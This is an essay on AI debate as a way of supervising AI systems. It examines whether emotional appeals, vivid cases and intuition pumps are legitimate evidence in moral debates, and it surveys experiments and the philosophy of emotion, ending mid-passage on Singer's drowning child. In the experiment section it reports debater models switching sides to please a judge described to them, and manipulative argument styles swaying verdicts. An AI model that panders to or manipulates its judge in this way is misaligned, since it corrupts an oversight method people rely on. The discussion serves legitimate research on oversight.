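# Emotional appeals and intuition pumps in AI debates on moral questions: when they are legitimate

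## AI debate and the difference a moral question makes

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which wins. Researchers study it mainly as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. A judge who could never have found the right answer may still be able to tell which debater argued better. Most experiments have used questions with a known correct answer. Moral questions suit the procedure less well, partly because of the role emotion plays in answering them. A debater that moves the judge to pity or anger may be distracting from the question, or it may be drawing attention to part of what the question is about.

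### How the procedure works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest form, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same, though experimenters usually assign the debaters opposite sides. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters are rewarded only for winning. Developers would train them by self-play, in which copies of one model repeatedly argue against each other. After training, nobody has to hold the debate, because a well-trained debater should open with the answer it could have defended.

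The 2018 paper illustrates this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even though nobody has mentioned Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. A complete case for either place would be a branching tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to read, and the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best line, the result on that branch is evidence of how the others would have gone.

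Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, offers a more exact way to describe the idea. Let H be a quick checking procedure that stands in for the judge. On its own, H can settle only questions q that are easy enough to answer directly. With one debater, it can also settle questions where the debater finds a proof x and H checks it. With two debaters, the test becomes whether some statement x survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds a quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it depends on H correctly judging the small final step to which the debaters have narrowed their whole dispute.

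With human judges, the scheme depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a lying debater should expect to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether it holds in a given setting has to be tested. In the paper's own small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing one pixel per turn to a judge program that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images.

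### Why emotion looks like noise, and when it may not be

On questions like these, an emotional appeal seems irrelevant. Whether the passport arrives in time does not depend on how the judge would feel about a ruined holiday. A debater that describes the scene at the check-in desk raises its chance of winning without giving any reason to believe its answer, and it could do so just as well when arguing for the wrong answer. Such tactics make winning a less reliable sign of being right, and they need not be emotional. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that manipulative styles of argument, such as padding and needless jargon, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

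The rules of AI debate give emotional appeals another way to influence the judge. To keep debates short, the rules let a debater win by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's points, without answering the rest. Irving and colleagues anticipated that human judges might not follow this rule. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and its opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the other. However, Irving and colleagues also cite a finding that strong negative emotions made people less prone to belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) left open whether people judge better when debates keep to calm factual statements or when they stir strong feelings.

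So far, the answer has been separate from the judge's emotional reaction, but moral questions may not allow that separation. Suppose the question is whether doctors may lie to a dying man to spare him distress, and a debater describes such a man spending his last week planning a journey he will never make. The judge recoils. This may only be a response to a sad story, but it may also be how the judge notices that the lie took something from the man, and that loss is part of the moral question. Philosophers dispute whether emotions can justify moral beliefs, but they commonly test moral principles against people's reactions to cases. A judge who learned to discount every such reaction might discard relevant evidence along with irrelevant feelings.

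Moral debates differ from factual ones at the last step. A dispute about a digit ends at a pixel and a dispute about a passport ends at a delivery time, so the judge has something to look at. A moral dispute may end at a case, where the judge contributes a verdict on the case itself. Irving and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2018, writing that one can believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still be sceptical about complex moral questions. They asked whether people could be talked out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". The phrase implies that a sentiment can be wrong, and presumably also right, but gives no way to tell which.

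Researchers have no independent way to check a judge's answer to a moral question. Irving and Askell point out that if they did, developers would train on that source of truth directly and not need debate. They suggest a partial substitute, which is to test whether debate reduces a known bias. Studies have found that employers respond differently to otherwise identical job applications depending on whether the applicant's name sounds white or African American. Nobody knows whether a given applicant ought to get an interview, but most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name, so an experimenter could measure whether a few rounds of debate shrink the effect. This test would cover only that one bias, and it wouldn't show which of the judge's other reactions deserve weight.

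### Appeals, cases, pumps and intuitions

Four related terms are easy to confuse. An *emotional appeal* is an attempt to support a claim by evoking an emotion in the audience, as when a speaker arguing for a larger ambulance service asks the judge to imagine waiting beside a parent who has stopped breathing. A *vivid case* is a real or imagined example told in concrete detail so that the audience reacts to it, such as a description of one family's kitchen on the morning after a flood, with the waterline above the table. *Intuition pump* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a thought experiment built to produce a particular intuition. In a familiar one, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Most people conclude that the surgeon must not do this, and philosophers usually use that response to argue against the view that only the number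 of lives counts. A *moral intuition* is a moral judgment that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other beliefs, such as the judgment that it is wrong to torture a cat for fun.

One speech can involve all of these, but they can also occur separately. The flooded kitchen is a vivid case, but it becomes part of an argument only when somebody adds that the council should have repaired the dyke. The surgeon case works in two flat sentences with no detail. A speaker who tells the audience that it ought to be ashamed makes an emotional appeal without describing any case. An intuition can also come without emotion. Most people see at once that two pupils who wrote identical exam papers should get the same mark, and few feel much about it. Taking the emotion out of a debater's speech would therefore leave many of the intuitions it relies on unchanged.

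### The drug and the vaccination programme

In a hypothetical case, a health authority can afford either a drug that will save one child, whose name everyone in the debate knows, or a vaccination programme that it expects to prevent five deaths among people nobody can yet name. Debater A argues for the drug and tells the child's story, including the diagnosis, the parents and the school place being held for the child. Debater B argues for the programme.

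Part of this dispute is about facts, such as whether the drug works as well as A says, how firm the estimate of five is, and whether the authority could put the programme off for a year and pay for both. On these questions the debate can run much as the holiday debate did, and if A exaggerates, B can catch it. But suppose the two sides agree on all of that. A can still tell the story, and every sentence of it may be true. In that case B has no lie to refute, and the central claim, which is about lies, does not apply.

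B can reply that the story should not decide the matter, since each of the five would have a story too if anyone knew who they were. A can answer that the authority is facing an actual child, and that the judge is reluctant to turn the child away because the judge recognizes a duty. The judge then has to work out whether this reluctance responds to a moral reason or comes from how the story was told. If it comes from the telling, A may win when it should lose. If it responds to a real reason, B may win by talking the judge out of something the judge had seen correctly.

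### An experiment without an answer key

Few debate experiments have used questions of this kind. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) started with 300 subjective questions, most of them short moral scenarios. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. In another, a teacher catches a struggling pupil cheating in an exam the pupil has to pass. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model first answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and removed every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

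Before a debate in which the speakers took turns, a debater read a description of the judge and could choose its side. The researchers had written the description to clash with the debater's prior view. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution would read that the judge was a vindictive person with a taste for vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side that suited the person described, but rarely switched when they got no description. In the health authority example, a debater that had consistently favoured the vaccination programme might well take up the child's cause on hearing that the judge has a sick daughter. The actual judge never played the part described and had instructions to stay objective, so the finding shows what debaters do to please an audience but not whether it works.

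Speaking order also mattered. In these sequential debates, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying and gets the last word. With even-handed judging, the second speaker would have won about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing. It won far more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Having both sides write simultaneously removes this asymmetry. Human judges may favor the first speaker instead. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, they were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so differences between the stories may explain some of that gap.

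Carro and colleagues also found that debaters won more often when they argued for their own prior view. But a separate model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view on the same question, and it tended to rate the arguments *against* that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers take the pattern of wins as support for the central claim, counting a debater as lying when it defends what it does not believe.

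The judge may already have agreed with the debaters, which would explain the wins just as well. It picked the same side in roughly 85% of repeated debates on a given question, whoever was arguing, which suggests that its prior view strongly influenced its decisions. If the debaters mostly shared that view, a debater defending its own opinion was usually defending the judge's too. This is likely because many of the questions were lopsided, such as whether a court judge should take a large bribe or whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications.

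The experiment offers only indirect evidence about emotional appeals. None of the criteria for rating arguments concerned emotion, so nobody knows how often the debaters told moving stories or whether those stories won. No person judged any of the debates, the judge was not much less capable than the debaters, and developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones. A year later, much the same team recruited human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges gained little in most settings and sometimes did worse. Those debates were about scientific and technological facts, so the researchers could mark the verdicts right or wrong. The difference between human and AI judges is another reason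 to be cautious about using Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts to predict how a person would respond to the child's story.

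## When an emotion is evidence for a moral claim

Debater A wants the judge to treat a reluctance to turn the sick child away as a reason for buying the drug. Whether the judge should depends partly on whether emotions can ever be evidence about right and wrong. The Stoics thought they could not. Seneca compared the passions to tigers and lions, which may seem tame and then turn savage. Few philosophers now reject emotions so completely, partly because of the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with frontal lobe damage. The damage had impaired their emotions, and they made poor practical decisions even though their intelligence scores had not fallen. This suggests that people need emotions to choose well, but something can help a person decide without being evidence for anything.

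### The argument from perception

Milona, in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* (2016), quotes an example from the philosopher Sabine Döring. Someone watches a carer punish a toddler harshly and feels indignant. To this onlooker the punishment seems unjust, much as it seems to a person looking at a cat on a mat that the cat is there. Philosophers say that the indignation *presents* the punishment as unjust, and they mean only that it seems unjust to the person who feels it. The argument that emotions are evidence builds on this comparison:

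1. When someone feels an emotion about a thing, the thing seems to that person to be good or bad in a particular way. A feared dog seems dangerous, and an act that arouses indignation seems unjust.
2. When an experience makes it seem to someone that the world is a certain way, that person has some reason to believe that it is, unless there is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens this support.
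3. So a person who feels indignant at an act has some reason to believe that the act is unjust, unless there is a defeater.

Cowan defends a version of this conclusion in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness* (2018). On the view he starts from, an emotion can support a moral belief without help from any other moral belief. For example, a man's guilt about lying to his partner can support his belief that the lie was wrong, even if he has no grounds for thinking that lying is wrong in general. This view allows that moral beliefs may have other sources of such support. Milona defends the bolder view that all substantive moral knowledge depends on emotion, as all knowledge of the physical world depends on the senses. A debater who wants the judge's pity to count as evidence needs only the weaker view.

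The argument is appealing partly because moral reasons have to stop somewhere. If someone asks why the punishment was unjust, the onlooker can say that it hurt a child who had done little wrong. If someone then asks why that matters, there may be nothing further to say. If reasons can end in indignation or guilt, they end in something familiar, and we don't have to suppose that people have a special faculty for detecting moral facts.

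### Whether emotions make things seem good or bad

Premise 1 depends on what an emotion is. In *Emotion and Perception*, Tappolet (2016) describes a huge dog leaping at a woman walking on a lonely mountain lane. She sees and hears the dog, takes it to be a threat, feels her heart pound, thinks she'll never escape and wants to run. Theorists disagree about which of these is the fear. William James thought it was the feeling of the bodily changes. If he was right, fear is an awareness of a racing heart, and it is hard to see how it could also be an appearance of danger.

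Others, including Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, have held that emotions are judgments. That would be just as bad for the argument, because if indignation already contains the judgment that an act is unjust, it can't be independent evidence for that judgment. The usual reply is that some emotions, which philosophers call recalcitrant, persist after the person has decided they are mistaken. A woman in a secure harness may know that she won't fall and still be afraid of falling. If her fear were a judgment, she would be like someone who believes both that she is in danger and that she is not. Mitchell (2017) points out in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* that her conflict seems different and milder. It is more like looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after the viewer has measured both.

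Tappolet therefore thinks emotions closely resemble sensory experiences. Both have a felt quality, and people cannot directly control either. She also holds that an emotion can present something as dangerous to a creature that has no concept of danger, which would explain how animals can be afraid.

The disagreement with James is harder to settle. Defenders of the perceptual theory say nobody can fully describe what indignation is like without mentioning the apparent injustice. Their opponents say they find only bodily sensations when they attend to their own emotions. Milona and Naar call this debate largely a stalemate in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases* (2020). Premise 1 is a reasonable view, but nobody has established it.

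### The biased interviewer

Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, argues against premise 2. She criticizes the view that an emotion supports a belief because the way the emotion feels makes the belief seem true. ("Dogmatism" is the name for the matching view about perception.) She borrows a case from the philosopher Michael Brady, in which an interviewer has a bad feeling about a job candidate that makes her seem untrustworthy. Harrison supposes that the feeling comes from a bias against women that the interviewer doesn't know about. The candidate seems untrustworthy to him and he has no defeater, so premise 2 implies that he has some reason to distrust her, but most people would say he has none.

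A defender could accept this result and add that the support is slight and easy to defeat. Harrison answers with a second case. A woman joins a racist community and wants to fit in, so she listens to its propaganda until people of a certain ethnicity strike her as suspicious. While she remembers how she came to react this way, the memory defeats any support her suspicions give her beliefs. Years later she has forgotten, so on the defender's view her suspicions now support her beliefs. It is hard to accept that forgetting gave her a justification.

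Harrison then considers ways to tighten the premise. One is to require that the person also seem aware of whatever would make the belief true. If that means the candidate's dishonesty itself, the interviewer passes, because she already seems dishonest to him. If it means the observable signs of dishonesty, such as evasive answers, he fails, but so does nearly everyone who finds a painting beautiful without being aware of all the features that make it so. Another way is to require that the feeling come from a skill at recognizing dishonesty. In that case, all the support for the belief may come from the background knowledge behind the skill, and none from the feeling.

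She concludes that the way an emotion feels is probably not enough to directly support a belief, but she leaves open whether emotions can support beliefs in combination with other beliefs and experiences. Cowan mentions another option, that an emotion supports a belief when a reliable process produced it. This excludes the interviewer's bias, but it requires showing that a given kind of emotion is reliable in the conditions in which people feel it, and Cowan leaves that task aside. The task would be difficult for a judge in an AI debate, who can't tell from the feeling alone whether it came from a reliable process.

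### Emotions rest on beliefs about the facts

Emotion also differs from perception in that it depends on an earlier mental state. A person can see that a tomato is red without first thinking about it, but nobody can be afraid of a dog without seeing it, hearing it or believing that it is there. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, whose objection Milona and Naar discuss, call this earlier state the emotion's cognitive base. They argue that because emotions always depend on such a base, emotions do not make people aware of the world in the way perception does.

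Milona and Naar reply that the dependence may be harmless. To fear a bear, someone must already think there is a bear, but they need not have thought about the reasons to avoid it. They can therefore still learn from their fear that the bear is dangerous.

A more troubling version of the objection concerns emotions based on unjustified beliefs. Cowan describes a man called James who tells colleagues at a Christmas party some intimate details about his partner, and then feels overcome with guilt. If James had no good reason to think he had said these things, his guilt would give him no reason to think he had done wrong. Cowan accepts this, and with it the conclusion that emotions don't justify beliefs entirely by themselves. But suppose James knows what he said, and believes that his partner matters to him and that trust is important in a relationship. None of this directly supports the claim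 that he acted wrongly, and Cowan argues that the guilt can supply the missing support. On his account, the emotion depends on other beliefs for the facts and adds a moral verdict. He admits in a footnote that an unemotional moral judgment might arise from the same facts just as well, in which case James might reach the same verdict, with as much support, without feeling guilty.

Milona and Naar also suggest a distinction that matters for debate, based on how a person knows about the thing that provokes the emotion. Indignation can support a moral belief directly when the person sees or remembers its object, but typically not when the person has only heard about it. In that case, the emotion and the belief can still serve together as premises in an inference. The distinction resembles one drawn by the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that people really do see a scene through a photograph,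 because a mechanical process produced the image, whereas a drawing depends on what the artist believed.

In an AI debate, the judge learns nearly everything about the case from a debater who is rewarded for winning. The judge's pity for the sick child is therefore at best one premise of an argument that also requires Debater A's account of the child to be true. If A made up the parents' years of sacrifice, any part of the pity that depended on them doesn't support the moral claim.

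Someone who imagines an act of cruelty may feel indignant although no such act took place, and it seems wrong to call the indignation a mistake. Milona and Naar propose that the emotion presents the act as one that *would be* cruel. In support, they point out that people who frighten themselves by imagining a bear don't run away. If this proposal is right, a judge can learn from a story everyone knows is invented, but only about what would be wrong if it happened. The debater must still show that the actual case is similar.

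### Whether emotions answer questions or raise them

Brady thinks the comparison with perception gets the role of emotions wrong. If someone asks why you believe a ball is green, you can say that you see it. If someone asks why you believe a dog is dangerous, it would be odd to say that you're afraid of it. You would say that it has rabies. In Brady's view, an emotion keeps your attention on something that may be important, which leads you to look for reasons that show whether it is. If you find them, those reasons justify your belief, and you no longer need the emotion to support it.

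Milona replies that emotions by their nature only hold attention, and that whether a person then reflects depends on how careful they are. Angry people tend to retaliate, and animals feel fear without asking whether it is accurate. Vision also draws attention and may prompt a second look, yet nobody concludes from this that knowledge of the physical world must come from some other source. Cowan adds that being justified in a belief is different from being able to show that it is justified. Most people are justified in believing that two and two make four, though they could say little to defend it.

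These replies show that an emotion might both prompt a search for reasons and be a reason itself. They help a debater less, because the other side in a debate is always entitled to ask why. A judge's belief that rests on a feeling nobody can put into words might be justified, but the opponent has nothing to examine or answer. Brady's point about ordinary conversation therefore applies more strongly to debate, even if he is wrong about how emotions justify beliefs.

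Brady also argues that emotions are indiscriminate. Fear starts on slight evidence because it is safer to flee from nothing than to ignore a predator, so people need reason to check it. Milona accepts that slight evidence can trigger fear, but he observes that emotions, unlike smoke alarms, usually respond to new information. A man whose toe has been trodden on stops being angry when he sees that the other person stumbled. Similarly, a hiker who thinks she sees a distant stream may walk closer and correct her first impression by looking again, finding only sunlight on rocks. Milona concludes that emotions tend to become more accurate as people learn more of the relevant facts. This is plausible for misunderstandings of this kind, but he supports it with examples, not measurements.

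András Szigeti, another critic whom Milona answers, regards emotions as mental shortcuts. For instance, people deciding how severely to punish someone tend to go by how outraged they feel. Szigeti argues that since people can rightly overrule a stubborn emotion, emotions can't be the final authority on what is good or bad. Milona responds that people also overrule what they see, based on other things they have seen. He describes a pedestrian who wanders onto a bicycle path and gets angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move. The pedestrian quickly decides his anger is mistaken, because he believes it is good to look out for people's safety, as the cyclist was doing. If that belief came from earlier emotions, then emotions have corrected an emotion. People can also discount their feelings when they know they are drunk or hurt by criticism, or when they trust someone else's judgment more than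 their own.

Another of Szigeti's examples bears directly on the vaccination programme. People feel little guilt about harms that many of them cause together, such as pollution, although these may be just as wrong as harms one person causes alone. Milona agrees that people know about wrongs they do not feel. Nobody can see a proton, but physicists learned about protons with the help of things they could see. Similarly, emotions may teach people that suffering and loss are bad, and people can combine this with the thought that morality requires unselfish concern for everyone's welfare. Milona concedes that he has no detailed account of how people combine the two.

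If he is right, the judge's feelings are not equally good evidence in the two debaters' cases. A strong feeling for the child may be evidence that the child's death would be terrible. But a weak feeling for the five strangers is no evidence that their deaths would be less terrible, because emotions often fail to respond to people nobody has described.

### Emotions that respond to the wrong features

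The critics discussed so far question whether emotions are the right kind of thing to be evidence. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have argued instead that some emotions are unreliable. Their main example is a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first, a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

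In "An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment" (2001), Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas of both types. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was up close and personal, as it is on the footbridge. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Singer explained this by evolution. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, so humans evolved a strong reaction to that sort of violence and none to throwing switches. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method that is a million years old or by a recent one, so people should give no weight to the difference in how the two cases feel. In "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008), Greene argued more broadly that many intuitions about rights and duties are emotional reactions to morally irrelevant features,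 and that this favours consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results.

In his reply, "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009), Selim Berker reconstructed the argument roughly as follows. The emotional response depends on how personal the harm is. But how personal a harm is doesn't matter morally. So the intuitions that come from this response deserve no weight. The second claim is a moral one that no brain scan could establish. Greene has to reach it by moral reflection, which presumably draws on intuitions of its own. Berker added that once someone accepts the claim, the brain scans are no longer needed, because comparing people's verdicts on the two cases would be enough. He also doubted that "personal" correctly describes the difference between the cases. Many philosophers would say that pushing the man uses his body as a tool, whereas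 the person on the side track dies as a side effect. If people are responding to that difference, their reaction may be a good one.

Greene argued in "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014) that science can matter a great deal to moral questions, even though it yields no moral conclusion alone, because people often don't know what their reactions depend on. In experiments by Greene and colleagues, more people approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor than of pushing him by hand. Almost everyone can agree that the muscles involved are morally irrelevant, but it took an experiment to show that they affected people's judgments. The test with names on job applications that Irving and Askell suggested for debate likewise combines a moral premise that few people dispute with a measurement of what influences the verdict.

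Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise, and Greene is right that experiments can supply facts to which such a premise applies. Together these points support judging emotions case by case. Evidence that an emotion depends on something irrelevant is a defeater for that emotion but not for others. Researchers have collected such evidence, of varying strength, about the wording of questions and about disgust. In the case of the sick child, an experimenter could find out whether the judge's reluctance depends on knowing the child's name. Whether it should depend on having a particular child in view is a moral question, and may be what A and B disagree about.

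### Fitting, justified and good to have

Someone who calls an emotion inappropriate may be making any of several criticisms. Echeverri, in *Emotional Justification* (2019), gives the example of laughing at a sexist joke. Amusement may be morally wrong, and unwise if the boss is listening and dislikes such jokes, but neither fact shows that the joke isn't funny. Concluding that the joke isn't funny because it is wrong to be amused commits what Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000). An emotion is *fitting* when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having, whether or not it is good to feel the emotion. Echeverri adds that an emotion can be *justified* or unjustified, depending on the person's grounds for it.

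Suppose that Nora works in a care home and is indignant at a colleague, whom she believes to be stealing from a resident. There are at least three ways the story could go:

- The colleague is stealing, but Nora suspects him only because she dislikes his accent. She shouts at him, and he destroys the receipts. Her indignation is fitting, but it is unjustified and does harm.
- The colleague is innocent, but someone has forged convincing records of the thefts. Nora shouts at him, and he resigns. Her indignation is justified, but it is unfitting and does harm.
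- The colleague is innocent and Nora merely dislikes his accent, but her complaints lead to an audit that catches a different thief. Her indignation is useful, but it is neither fitting nor justified.

When an emotion is evidence for a moral claim, it is evidence that its object has the relevant feature, so what matters is whether the emotion is fitting and justified. If B tells the judge that pity never cured anyone, B has said only that pity isn't useful. If A says it would be heartless not to feel for the child, A may be right about what a decent person would feel, but this doesn't show that the authority should buy the drug.

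### What a debater may do on each view

If emotions can be evidence, A may tell the child's story and the judge may give some weight to the reaction it produces, even if A has not named a principle. B can challenge this evidence, for instance by showing that part of the story is false or that the judge is reacting to something irrelevant. That weight should come from what the judge learns about the case, so retelling the same facts more movingly should not strengthen A's argument.

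If Brady is right that emotions only direct attention to reasons, A may still tell the story but must also state the reasons. A might say that the authority has already promised the family treatment, or that the child has no other chance of surviving. The judge should then decide on the strength of those claims, and B can dispute them like any others.

If the emotion is unreliable, the appeal adds no evidence, even when it happens to favour the correct answer. The judge should try to set the feeling aside, and the debate would lose nothing under a rule against such appeals, except perhaps some of the judge's attention. But whoever proposes the rule must show that the kind of emotion it covers is unreliable. Singer and Greene's argument doesn't show that emotions in general are unreliable.

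These theories are also hard to apply to an AI judge, because they concern someone who feels something. If a language model rates the child's story as compelling, the rating might reflect how people have written about sick children. It would then be second-hand evidence of human reactions at best.

When the judge is human, Brady's view and his critics' lead to much the same practice, because on both views the judge's emotion depends on A's account of the facts, which A has to defend. The views differ when A has stated every available fact and reason, B has answered them all, and the judge still feels that it would be wrong to turn the child away. For Cowan and Milona, that feeling may still be some evidence that it would be wrong, while Brady thinks a feeling that no reason supports is an unanswered question and the judge should not decide the debate on it.

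## Intuition pumps and vivid cases as arguments

Debater A can describe another case, get the judge's verdict on it, and argue that the health authority's choice is similar, instead of asking the judge to trust a feeling about the sick child. Philosophers often argue this way. Daniel Dennett gave the practice its best-known name, the "intuition pump," and popularized a test for catching its abuses.

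### Dennett's term

Dennett (1980) coined the term "intuition pump" in *The milk of human intentionality*, a short reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with rules for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he produces answers that convince people outside that he understands Chinese, though he doesn't. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything. Dennett thought Searle had won readers' agreement by telling the story in a misleading way.

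The forum essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects Dennett's remarks on intuition pumps over the decades. In 1980 he called an intuition pump typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool", useful for getting others to see what the speaker already believes but rarely for discovering anything, though he said he loved using them himself. His later accounts of what he had meant don't quite agree. In Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, Dennett recalled that the term was derogatory at first and said of such devices, "They're not arguments, they're stories." In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he wrote that readers who thought the term dismissive had misunderstood him. By then he considered some pumps excellent, some dubious and a few deceptive. He also thought an unconvincing pump could still be useful, because it might draw attention to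 a mistaken assumption behind it.

Sandis (2013), in a review of Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, complained that the word "intuition" in "intuition pump" makes people's verdicts on cases sound like hunches, when they often rest on deep commitments or a need for consistency. Dennett gave intuitions less authority than many philosophers do. According to Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, he treated them as open to revision, especially in the light of science. But this is compatible with Sandis's point, since people can revise their deep commitments too.

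### Varying the case

Dennett credits his test to Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited the collection *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter advised treating an intuition pump as a device with many settings and to "turn all the knobs", checking whether the same intuition appears each time. They listed at least five knobs for Searle's room, including the size of the system, its speed and the sort of being inside, and argued that the verdict shifts as one turns them. A reader who considers the enormous program needed to hold a conversation, and not just the man, may no longer find it obvious that the whole system understands nothing.

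Hofstadter was especially suspicious of Searle's phrase "bits of paper", which he thought led readers to picture far too small a program. His commentary misquoted it as "a few slips of paper", and Searle accused the editors of fabricating a quotation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted the misquotation but denied that it was deliberate. He later remarked that if such a tiny change could determine whether the thought experiment worked, that rather supported Hofstadter's complaint.

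A moral example comes from a video transcript, Big Think's *Daniel Dennett Dissects a Bad Thought Experiment*. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen had written about what neuroscience implies for free will. They imagined evil scientists who create a man called Mr. Puppet and design him for a life of crime. He is as rational as anyone else. When he kills someone in a drug deal gone wrong, Greene and Cohen expect the reader to conclude that he isn't really responsible. They can then ask how ordinary criminals differ from him, since they did not choose their genes or upbringing either. Dennett retells the story with these changes:

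- He removes the scientists, because Greene and Cohen had said that their evil intent was irrelevant. An indifferent environment now produces the man.
- He removes the idea of design, because an indifferent environment has no intentions. The man is simply very likely to commit some crime.
- He replaces the drug deal with embezzlement. The victim is now someone who witnessed it.
- He renames Mr. Puppet "Captain Autonomy".

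Dennett then adds details to the new version. Captain Autonomy is a Harvard graduate at the bank Lehman Brothers who has found a clever way to steal a few million dollars. When another man is about to expose him, he lures the man to a high balcony and pushes him off. It is no longer clear that Captain Autonomy isn't responsible. Dennett doesn't claim to have shown that he *is* responsible, only that supposedly irrelevant details have made a huge difference.

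Dennett's changes accumulate, so his retelling can't show which of them matters most. He also adds details that push readers' intuitions the other way. Luring someone to a balcony takes planning, and "Captain Autonomy" is no more neutral than "Mr. Puppet". It would be fairer to call the man Mr. Jones and change one detail at a time.

One of the original details, that scientists designed Mr. Puppet, may also deserve its influence on readers. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causing something from controlling it. Scientists who design a man to commit crimes arguably control him, whereas a bad neighbourhood may influence a man without controlling him. If this difference affects responsibility, readers are right to respond to the scientists, and Greene and Cohen were wrong to call them irrelevant. The verdict on Mr. Puppet could then be correct without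 applying to ordinary criminals.

A verdict can therefore be reliable even if it changes when the case changes. As with Greene's trapdoor experiment, people still have to decide whether the feature that made the difference matters morally. Sometimes this is easy. In *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, Brun (2017) cites research in which skin colour influenced the moral judgments of people who were strongly committed to the view that it is irrelevant. They would have to reject the influence by their own standards. It is much harder to decide whether it matters that someone designed Mr. Puppet.

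### From a case to a conclusion

An argument from a case usually has four parts:

1. *Scenario.* The speaker describes a situation, real or imagined.
2. *Verdict.* The audience judges what someone in that situation ought to do, or may do.
3. *Likeness.* The speaker claims that the disputed question resembles the scenario in every respect that matters to the verdict.
4. *Conclusion.* The same verdict therefore applies to the disputed question.

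Brun calls the scenario and the verdict the "core" of a thought experiment, and notes that people can use the same core in several different arguments. Dennett's remark that intuition pumps are stories and not arguments is true only of the core. A debater who adds the claim that the scenario resembles the case under debate has made an argument, and an opponent can say which part of it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* also separates the imagined scenario from the narrative used to convey it. If a debater's case supports a verdict only in its most moving version, the support may come from the narrative rather than the scenario.

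Brun lists several uses for cases besides supporting or refuting a claim. A case may illustrate a principle, persuade an audience to accept it, or help someone discover which features of a situation matter. It may also form part of a theory, as when John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. One case can serve several of these purposes. Brun sees nothing wrong with persuasion as such, but he objects to presenting a case that merely illustrates or persuades as if it gave a reason.

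### The drowning child

Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) contains one of the best-known cases in ethics. As an argument for giving to famine relief, it runs as follows:

1. A child is drowning in a shallow pond. You can pull the child out, but you will ruin your shoes and miss what you had planned for the day.
2. You ought to pull the child out.
3. Giving to famine relief is similar in every respect that matters, because you can prevent a death at small cost to yourself.
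4. So you ought to give to famine relief.

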